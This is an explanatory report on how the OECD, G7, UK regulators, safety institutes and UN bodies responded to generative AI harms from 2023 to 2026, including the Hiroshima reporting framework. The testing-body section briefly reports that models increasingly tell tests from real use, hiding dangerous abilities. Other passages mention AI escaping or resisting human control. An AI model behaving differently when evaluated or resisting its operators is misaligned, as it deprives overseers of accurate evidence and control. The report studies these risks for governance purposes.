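# International responses to generative AI harms, 2023 to 2025: the OECD AI Principles, national AI safety institutes and new multilateral bodies

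## What harms were governments responding to, and what kinds of body could respond?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or code on request. It reached a mass audience when the US company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. During 2023 governments began to respond to the harm people were doing with it, and to the greater harm that some researchers expected. They worked partly through existing organisations: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies; the G7 group of large industrial democracies; the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union; and the United Nations. Several governments also opened technical institutes to test AI models, and a few jurisdictions passed laws. Most of these bodies can only ask a company to change what it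 does, though a few can order it to.

Many generative AI products run on general-purpose models, which can each do many tasks and support many products. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains how developers make them. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In training, an algorithm feeds the network very large quantities of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The model learns patterns from these examples, so developers don't write rules for each task. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies attempt it. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier AI. The breadth of general-purpose models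 makes them awkward to regulate, since a model that writes working software can also write malware. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run a copy and makes the release impossible to reverse.

### The main harms

Fraud is the clearest case of measurable loss. Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings that imitate real people. Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* that the employee put aside his first suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. Arup told Prakash that the fraudsters had compromised none of its internal systems, so ordinary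 computer security would not have stopped them. Americans filed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 a complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassment keeps many victims from reporting, so the true total is probably higher.

Around the new year of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, had its built-in chatbot Grok make sexual deepfakes by asking it to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over eleven days, including 23,000 of children.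 Its researchers worked from a random sample of 20,000 images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The two totals differ partly because the nonprofit included men and children and covered a slightly longer period. No group of people using editing software could have produced either number of abusive images in that time. The practice is not limited to Grok. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent.

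The standard example of false information comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording circulated in which the journalist Monika Tódová and Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, appeared to discuss electoral fraud. IPI's *Deepfake audio of Dennik N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse* reports that the conversation never took place but that the clip reached thousands of users. Tódová and Šimečka quickly denied it, but the clip appeared during the "silence period" before the vote, when Slovak law keeps the media from discussing the election. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost, and *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a study of the case, describes how commentators speculated that a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. A poll lead followed by a defeat is weak evidence for that, and the wider evidence is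 also weak. Governments were responding to a danger that people could easily imagine but researchers had trouble measuring. Bengio and colleagues found that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

Privacy and copyright complaints concern the data used to build a model as well as its output. On 3 February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the chatbot Grok. The regulator wanted to know whether the companies had processed personal data lawfully in building and running Grok (Ofcom, 2026). In a copyright case filed in September 2023, the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had copied members' books without permission to train its models.

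Chatbots can also harm the person using them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Bengio and colleagues refer to several deaths after long exchanges with chatbots, and add that investigations continue. It is for the courts to decide how much the chatbot contributed in any one case. Tens of millions of people are exposed to such risks through companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner.

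The last group of harms is help with attacks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists assistance in planning attacks with explosives among recent cases. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues report strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations, though nobody has established whether this has made attacks more numerous or more damaging. The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests before release rather than from actual attacks. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make such a weapon, so they released them with extra safeguards.

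### Present harms and expected ones

The evidence for most of the harms above comes from victims, invoices and court filings. For others, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, it comes from laboratory studies, modelling and argument. Based on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape control but were improving in the relevant skills. They describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected when the harm arrives.

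Different institutions largely handled the two groups of harm. Privacy authorities, communications regulators and courts took up deepfakes, data and copyright, mostly under laws unrelated to frontier AI. Governments addressed the severe risks through the new testing institutes and a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Bletchley declaration mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy but focused on frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at that summit commissioned, has since narrowed its focus further in that direction. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition left them out.

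The two overlap in places. Cyberattacks belong to both, and the 2026 edition kept its chapter on fraud and sexual deepfakes because better models make fakes harder to spot. The scientific panel the UN set up in 2025 does not use this division. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas in the panel's first report, including the science of AI, security, child safety, culture and the economy.

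### Four kinds of body

A body that sets standards writes down how developers, users of AI and governments ought to behave. The OECD did this in 2019 with its AI Principles, part of a text that it revised in 2023 and 2024 with generative AI in mind. Under one principle, people should be able to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm, but the OECD does not inspect systems to check this. Such a standard has influence when other governments copy its definitions and wording, so that companies face the same expectations in several countries. Within weeks of the OECD adopting its principles, the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them.

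A testing body produces evidence. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff set a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software or giving expert laboratory instructions. Ideally they do this before the public can use the model, which is called pre-deployment testing, but they need access to the model, which the developer controls. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

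A convening body brings governments together. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics and civil society among the participants. The meeting called for an inclusive and collaborative global system for governing AI, according to Zhang's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Such calls are not binding, and convening bodies matter more for the work they start, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which exists because governments agreed to it at Bletchley.

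A regulator applies law to particular companies, as Ofcom did with X over the Grok images. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation, which X met. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on illegal and harmful content online. Three days later X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, but Ofcom continued its investigation. Ofcom (2026) said that if it found a breach, it could order X to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

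Those powers apply only to the services the Act covers: those on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. In February 2026 a chatbot fell wholly outside the Act if people could talk only to the chatbot, it did not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it could not generate pornographic content. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where users had shared the images, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, even though the same company had made both tools and the harm to the person in the photograph might be the same.

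### What makes a commitment binding

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the AI Principles, is soft law, meaning a written commitment that carries political weight but no legal duty or penalty. The OECD describes its Recommendations as "not legally binding" but expects governments to do their best to carry them out. Governments that sign up to one are called Adherents and need not be OECD members. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that Argentina and Brazil adhered in May 2019 alongside the members. The OECD could instead have adopted a Decision, which binds all members except those that abstain.

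Binding law creates legal duties through treaties, statutes or regulations. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to report illegal content to the government. The EU's AI Act contains a duty to report serious incidents to national regulators. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, no other jurisdiction had adopted a requirement to report incidents involving general-purpose AI.

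A treaty binds a state in two steps. The government first signs the treaty, endorsing the text and signalling that it intends to join. The state later consents to be bound by ratifying it, usually after a vote in its parliament. The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 5 September 2024, but signing did not bind either to its full obligations. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

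Even a ratified treaty may give nobody compulsory power over companies, meaning a legal right to demand information, access or a change of conduct, backed by a sanction. In the week after Ofcom opened its investigation, it sent X legally binding requests for information, which a company must answer accurately, completely and on time. In September 2026, in a case unrelated to AI, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for failing to respond to such a request.

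The main international steps ran as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima process on generative AI |
| October 2023 | The G7 publishes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | The OECD revises its AI Principles |
| May 2024 | South Korea and the UK host the second summit, in Seoul |
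| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature |
| November 2024 | The network of national AI safety institutes holds its first meeting |
| February 2025 | The OECD launches a reporting framework for the G7 code |
| February 2025 | France hosts the third summit, in Paris |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI |
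| February 2026 | India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi |
| July 2026 | The UN panel publishes its preliminary report, and the Global Dialogue first meets |

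## What do the OECD AI Principles ask for, and what follows if a government ignores them?

A government that signs the OECD's Recommendation on AI and then ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty. The text has still had some influence, most visibly through its definition of an AI system, which the EU used in a statute and the Council of Europe in a treaty. Any effect on how companies build or sell generative AI is much harder to show, partly because the OECD collects little evidence about it.

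The Recommendation began with a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. OECD committees turned their work into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019. The first half sets out five principles for "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, from planning and data collection to retirement. Both a company that trains a model and a bank that uses it to answer customers are AI actors. The second half makes five recommendations to governments. People usually call all ten the OECD AI Principles.

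### The ten principles

Under the first and broadest principle, everyone involved with AI should pursue "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet", which include greater creativity, less inequality and protection of the environment. Under the second, AI actors should respect the rule of law and human rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, and should build in safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The third, on transparency, is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge its output. The fourth, on safety, is that a system should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, both in normal use and under "foreseeable use or misuse". The fifth makes AI actors accountable for all of this. They should keep records that let someone trace how a system produced an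 output, and they should manage risks throughout the system's life.

Almost all of these duties are qualified. Information should be "appropriate to the context", safeguards should be "consistent with the state of the art", and accountability depends on the actor's role. Some flexibility is sensible, since a dentist who uses a chatbot to book appointments can't take the precautions that OpenAI can. But the OECD appoints nobody to decide what is appropriate in a given case, so each company decides for itself unless national law specifies what is required.

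The recommendations to governments read more like an industrial policy. Governments should invest in AI research, make data and computing power more available, and consider controlled settings where companies can test new systems. They should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". They should also train workers, support those whose jobs AI displaces, and cooperate with one another on technical standards and ways of measuring progress. None of these recommendations is to ban a use of AI, license developers or fund a regulator. Protection comes from a separate clause, under which adherents should "promote and implement" the five principles for AI actors by whatever means they choose.

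### What changed for generative AI

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, six months before it revised the rest of the Principles. The definition now describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The revision added "content" to the examples of outputs, which were already predictions, recommendations and decisions. Before the change, a lawyer could have argued that a program that writes an essay or draws a face produces none of these and so falls outside the definition. The OECD also made clear that a system's objectives may be implicit, which suits models that learn from examples, and that some systems keep changing after their release.

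At a meeting in May 2024, ministers revised the principles. The old wording appears in the *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, a review that the OECD (2024) prepared for the meeting. The main differences between that wording and the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are as follows.

| Subject | 2019 wording | Since May 2024 |
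|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Systems stay safe under foreseeable misuse | AI actors also need safeguards against deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and use outside the intended purpose |
| False information | No mention | AI actors address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies; mechanisms support "information integrity" where technically feasible |
| Harmful systems | No mention of shutting them down | People can override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm |
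| Explanations | People can challenge an outcome using plain information about its logic | People get plain information "where feasible and useful", now including data sources, and separate information for a challenge |
| Risk management | Under the safety principle; covers privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Under accountability; adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, and limits bias to "harmful bias" |

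The principles already included risk management before 2024. The OECD moved it that year because it had concluded that the duty applies to every principle, not only safety. It also lengthened the list of risks. The review attributes the addition of intellectual property to generative AI, which had set off disputes over unlicensed training data. "Information integrity" is also a response to generative AI. The OECD uses the term for conditions in which people can find accurate, evidence-based information from a range of sources.

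The 2024 revision made the text less demanding in one respect. Under the 2019 wording, people who challenged an AI system's decision were supposed to get plain, easily understood information about the reasons for it. Since 2024 the plain-language requirement applies only where it is "feasible and useful", and it no longer appears in the clause on challenges. Developers of large models may welcome this, since nobody can yet explain fully and simply why such a model produced a particular sentence, but it is less welcome to people trying to contest a decision.

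The review connects the clause on overriding a system to the fear that humans could lose control of AI, which governments had discussed at Bletchley in November 2023. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article about the update, however, presents the principles as a response to "tangible AI risks" such as misuse and privacy violations, not hypothetical ones. Both accounts can be right, because the clause covers any system that shows "undesired behaviour", including a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice today and a far more capable system that might resist its operators.

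### The principles applied to a cloned voice

A hypothetical fraud shows how much the revised OECD AI Principles settle. One company trains a model that can imitate any voice from a short recording, and a second builds it into a phone app. A fraudster uses the app to call a retired man in his daughter's voice and ask for €5,000.

For the model's developer, this is "intentional misuse" and easy to foresee. The developer should have safeguards against it, and should have assessed the risk while designing the model, while collecting recordings and after release. It should also keep records of its data, and be able to repair or withdraw the model if many people began using it for fraud. A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published, yet the 2024 revision also asks governments to encourage investment in "open-source tools", which could include models of this kind. The OECD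 gives no guidance on what to do when these aims conflict.

The app company has duties of its own, because it runs the service and deals with the users. It could check users' identities, require proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning, or add an inaudible watermark to the audio that phone companies can detect. The OECD asks for safeguards only in general terms, and for cooperation with suppliers and users to reduce risk, without naming any of these measures. Under the transparency principle, the company should also make people aware that they are interacting with AI, and that ought to include the man who answers the phone. The fraudster is also an AI actor because he operates an AI system, so the OECD's call for AI actors to respect the rule of law applies to him.

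Under the principles, the government should review whether its existing law covers the fraud and adapt it if necessary. It should also help people acquire the skills to deal with AI and work with other governments, which matters if the caller is abroad. It does not have to create a criminal offence, arrange compensation or require the app company to report frauds. The victim should be able to get information with which to challenge the system's output. That would help someone whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a benefit, but it would not get this man's money back.

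Suppose the developer requires a recorded statement of consent from every speaker, while a competitor has users tick a box. The developer's safeguard is plainly stronger, and a fraudster would choose the competitor's product. But both companies could maintain that their safeguards are appropriate to the context, and the OECD has no procedure for judging between them. The difference has consequences for the companies only if a government writes and enforces a more exact rule.

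### Who has signed, and what a signature commits them to

The Recommendation is soft law, with no complaints procedure, no right of inspection and no provision for suspending an adherent. A binding Decision could have included a monitoring mechanism. The OECD defends the softer form by arguing that countries differ and should be able to adapt the principles "at a manageable pace". This argument has some merit, since the adherents include the United States, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to imagine all three accepting the same binding rules on human rights and AI.

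The number of adherents has grown slowly since 2019, when AIhub counted 42 countries. By December 2023 there were 46: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU became the 47th in 2024. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) described it as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would bring the total to 48. The OECD's overview page still gives 47, as does *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, which counts 38 members and nine partners. But the eight non-member countries and the EU already make nine partners without Saudi Arabia, so the current total is more likely 48.

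Neither China nor India adheres to the OECD AI Principles, although both endorsed the G20's version. India belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, a 46-member group that formed a partnership with the OECD in July 2024, but membership is separate from adherence to the principles.

The OECD has more leverage over countries that want to become members. Its terms of accession require them to accept all the substantive legal instruments in force when the OECD Council invites them to join, including the AI Recommendation. Accepting the Recommendation does not make it binding, however, and the OECD loses this leverage once a country is a member.

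### How the OECD follows up

The OECD's digital policy committee must report to the Council on how adherents are carrying out the Recommendation. The next report is due within five years of the 2024 revision, so by May 2029. After that, the committee must report at least once every ten years. The OECD can act sooner, as it did with the definition in 2023, but ten years is a long interval for this technology. ChatGPT appeared during the first reporting period, which lasted five years.

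Between reports, the OECD relies mainly on surveys. Twice a year it asks a contact point in each participating government to report new AI policies, with details such as the budget and the intended beneficiaries. The answers go into a public database on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website launched in February 2020. The database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Governments can report almost anything to do with AI, so an entry is not necessarily evidence that anyone is building safer AI. The OECD's *International AI Olympiad* (2025) entry, for instance, records that Saudi Arabia was hosting an international AI competition. The Saudi contact point added it in August 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it a month later.

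This database was also the main source for the 2024 review. The OECD combined the database with two earlier stocktaking reports and a questionnaire that it sent in December 2023 to the government delegates on its AI working party. The OECD found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and that three more were writing one. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of these.

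These totals show a lot of activity but are poor evidence that the Recommendation caused it. Jurisdictions that had not signed reported the other 170 initiatives. Some of the review's examples are also older than the Recommendation, including a 2016 French law that requires transparency about the algorithms government uses. *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, a page on the OECD's website, goes further than the review and describes more than 1,000 initiatives in the database as following the principles. The review does not mention any requirement that initiatives follow the principles to be included in the database.

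The review also gives more figures for efforts to promote AI than for efforts to restrain it. It reports 400 initiatives on data, computing and other infrastructure, more than 300 on inclusive growth and well-being, about 290 on research and more than 200 on skills. It gives examples but no totals for transparency, safety and accountability, the principles that bear most directly on harm from generative AI. Its assessment of each of the ten principles begins with "Evidence indicates progress". A government could receive that assessment by announcing a policy, because the OECD did not measure whether companies had changed their products or whether fewer people had come to harm.

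Few governments answered some parts of the questionnaire. In one part, they chose the five greatest risks of generative AI from a list, and the OECD reported that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main ones. According to a note under the chart, seven adherents, or about 15%, answered this question. Seventeen answered the matching question on opportunities, and productivity came first.

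The review is more convincing when it reports problems, since neither the OECD nor the governments had much reason to invent them. Some adherents had struggled to turn the principles into practical measures because the principles are so general. Some were short of technical knowledge or money. They asked the OECD for detailed guidelines, technical standards and certification, and a few wanted a mechanism for monitoring progress, which suggests they did not think the existing surveys did this. Several governments added that the principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation.

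The OECD has since met part of this request by publishing due diligence guidance for responsible AI and, in February 2026, releasing *The OECD.AI Index*, which compares how countries carry out the Recommendation. To calculate the index, OECD statisticians estimate missing values for its 28 indicators, put the indicators on a common scale, weight them and add them up (OECD, 2026).

The index improves on counting policies, but it covers only OECD members and only the five recommendations to governments. The OECD's *AI Index* project page had described a measure based on all ten principles. The published version can help show whether a government invests in research or trains its workers, but it was not designed to show whether a company in that country lets its customers clone a stranger's voice.

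### The definition that other lawmakers copied

Governments have followed the Recommendation's definition of an AI system more closely than any other part of it. According to the OECD's review, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the November 2023 version. The convention also draws on the OECD's description of the AI system lifecycle. The OECD lists the United States and the United Nations among those that use its definitions in rules or guidance.

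This is much better evidence of influence than the number of national strategies, because anyone can compare the texts and the dates. The OECD changed its definition before the EU adopted its Act and before the Council of Europe's committee finished the convention in March 2024, so both could use the new wording. The principles themselves have had a less direct influence. The review reports that the UK and Israel based their own national AI principles on them, but those are not binding either. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their AI strategies drew on the principles. The principles also informed the Hiroshima code, the G7's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI.

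A law's definition of AI determines which products the law covers. If two jurisdictions define AI differently, the same customer service program may count as AI in one and as ordinary software in the other, and its maker must work out which rules apply in each. A shared definition removes that problem, and the OECD hopes it will also lead to national rules that are "different but not conflicting".

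Governments that share a definition do not necessarily take on the same duties, though. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a law firm's guide to AI regulation, says it is unclear whether the OECD's urging will keep national rules from diverging. In 2025, the EU and the United States moved in opposite directions, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report*. The EU's first bans on certain uses of AI took effect, while the United States shifted towards deregulation. Both adhere to the OECD Recommendation, and each could cite it to defend its approach, because it asks governments to protect rights and encourage innovation but has no rule for cases where the two conflict.

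## What do AI companies disclose under the G7 code that the OECD monitors?

Since February 2025 the OECD has invited AI companies to answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and it publishes their answers. The questions follow the G7's Hiroshima code and go directly to companies, unlike the OECD's surveys of governments. Several leading developers have submitted reports, which describe policies and testing methods, some at great length, but contain few results. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

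### From Hiroshima to a code of eleven actions

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023. G7 ministers had adopted a policy framework by December, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution review (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The ministers' framework includes guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for the organisations that develop it.

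Several of the code's eleven actions are about finding and reducing risk. Developers should test systems before release, watch for misuse afterwards, secure their models against theft, and protect personal data and intellectual property. Others are about openness. Developers should publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and disclose their risk management policies. They should also work on ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks. The remaining actions cover safety research, technical standards and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and disease.

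The code is voluntary, and at first the G7 had no way to check whether anyone followed it. Meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024, the G7 agreed to develop a way of monitoring it with the OECD's help. The OECD would monitor only organisations that chose to apply the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had committed to taking part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

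### How one report reaches the public

Anthropic, the US developer of the chatbot Claude, filed its first report on 15 April 2025, the deadline for the opening round. It was eligible because the United States belongs to the OECD. Organisations are also eligible if their country belongs to the Global Partnership on AI or adheres to the OECD Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so companies based there cannot take part, including the developers of some of the best models with published weights.

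The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, a questionnaire that Anthropic completed, has 39 questions in seven sections. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about its systems, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI content, what safety research it supports, and what it does for society. Only one is a yes-or-no question, and companies can answer the rest at any length.

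In more than 30 of the 39 answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic only directed the reader to other pages it publishes, mostly its "Transparency Hub". For example, when asked how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development, Anthropic named a section of the hub. It gave fuller answers on a few subjects, including staff training and the ways it reminds users that Claude is an AI. Anthropic can change the linked pages at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company was doing in April 2025, though the pages themselves may well be informative.

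OpenAI's report of the same title (2025) is three times as long and answers most questions directly. On copyright, OpenAI wrote that it filters out websites known to host pirated content, lets site owners opt out of training, and trains its models to refuse requests to recite protected text. The report describes OpenAI's policy but contains no evidence that would help settle the Authors Guild's lawsuit.

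When a report arrives, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Under the OECD's terms, staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", a page of names and logos. The OECD says in its disclaimer that this recognition does not endorse an organisation's practices or AI systems, or certify that the organisation complies with the code.

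The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page if it goes more than a year without reporting, gives information it knows to be inaccurate, or acts in a way that is "not in line with its submission". The last ground could apply to a company that doesn't do what it promised. But the OECD doesn't look for such discrepancies, so it would have to learn of them from a journalist, a court case or a former employee.

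In its questionnaire, the OECD asks whether a company documents incidents and shares information about them, but not how many it had, how serious they were or whom they harmed. A company could therefore answer all 39 questions without disclosing that its chatbot had encouraged a teenager's suicide.

### What the first reports contained

OECD pages give both 20 and 25 as the number of reports in the first round. The OECD had published 19 reports by the end of April 2025, and a twentieth followed in May. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published by the OECD in September 2025, analysed these 20. Five more organisations filed between October and December, which made 25 for the year. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page is wrong to give 25 as the number analysed, because the analysis appeared before the last five reports.

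The organisations behind the first 19 reports included Google, Microsoft and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, but also small consultancies and a Korean preparatory school. Larger companies often looked at effects on society as a whole, such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller ones concentrated on their own sector, according to *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an OECD article on the reports. Developers of highly capable models had also set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. At OpenAI, a model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

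Many organisations said they used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and some used AI tools to test other AI systems. OpenAI gave one of the more concrete accounts. Before launching its model GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. These figures show that OpenAI made an effort, but readers need a separate document to learn what the testers found and what OpenAI fixed.

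*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of its analysis, reports that most organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design, but few had adopted watermarks, cryptographic signatures or content credentials (records of a file's origin) to mark what it produces. Larger firms were trying these out. A notice inside an app doesn't reach people who see the output elsewhere. The Arup employee, for example, would have needed a mark on the video call itself and software that could detect it.

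The OECD acknowledged that the answers were sometimes hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues, who read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, show why. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Some answered as developers and others as deployers, organisations that put AI systems to use. The shortest report was 9 pages and the longest, Microsoft's, was 60. Comparing Microsoft's report with Anthropic's shorter one would reveal little about which company tests its models more thoroughly.

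Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting. Reports described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. The reviewers partly blamed the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation does something but not the details. For instance, companies confirmed that they had policies on privacy but revealed little about how they keep personal details out of a model's answers.

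### Version 2.0 and the companies that signed up

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Version 2.0 distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy the results, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. In the first round, a consultancy with no model of its own faced the same questions about training data as OpenAI. The OECD (2026) also made the form simpler and more structured, and updated it for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These changes respond to requests from companies that filed in 2025 and should make the answers easier to compare, although the OECD still does not verify them.

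More than 50 organisations pledged to file reports under the new version, and about 20 of them had done so by the end of November 2026. Others filed without pledging, so the OECD published 35 reports in 2026, up from 25 in 2025. Ten came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none the year before. The record for some of the best-known model developers at the end of November was as follows.

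| Developer | Report published in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Report published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, in October | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, in April | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes, in April | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes, in April | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Google filed in April 2025, and a 2026 entry from an unnamed US organisation is probably also Google's. Of the 13 companies that committed in February 2025, only Amazon did not file that April. Its report appeared on 31 October, more than six months after the deadline. xAI has not filed at all, which is more serious because its chatbot, Grok, produced sexual deepfakes. The OECD can do nothing when a company does not file.

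Some early participants have also stopped reporting, at least for now. Of the 20 organisations in the OECD's first sample, six had no new report by the end of November 2026, although the original terms require one every 12 months. The six include the Japanese technology group SoftBank, which had pledged to file again.

The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to submit reports by 1 September 2026. It published 31 of the year's reports together on 2 October, but the analysis had not appeared on its reporting pages by the end of November. Until it does, there is no official assessment of whether the new questions have produced better answers.

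### Is it worth publishing answers that nobody checks?

The best evidence for the framework concerns its effect inside companies. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. A company may discover while writing its report, for example, that it has never recorded who can stop a risky release. These accounts are plausible, but they come from companies that chose to take part and had some reason to justify the time they spent.

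Companies also have a commercial reason to report, because businesses that buy AI services can use the reports to examine a supplier's safeguards before signing a contract. Salesforce, a US software company that was among the first to file, titled its article on the subject *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. But a careful company gains an advantage only if customers can tell it apart from a careless one that writes well. Participants in the first round strongly objected to any ranking of reports, arguing that it could penalize companies for being honest and discourage them from taking part. The objection is reasonable for unverified reports, because a company that admitted its weaknesses would rank below one that hid them, but it would be much weaker if the reports were verified.

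Bogen and colleagues proposed that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, when, and with what findings. They also suggested that governments and large customers consider good reports when awarding contracts or funding. Such incentives seem necessary, because even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework, fewer than half had submitted a report by the time of the review.

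It is also unclear how much of what companies reported doing resulted from the code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. Some companies may simply have been describing steps they were taking to comply with that legislation.

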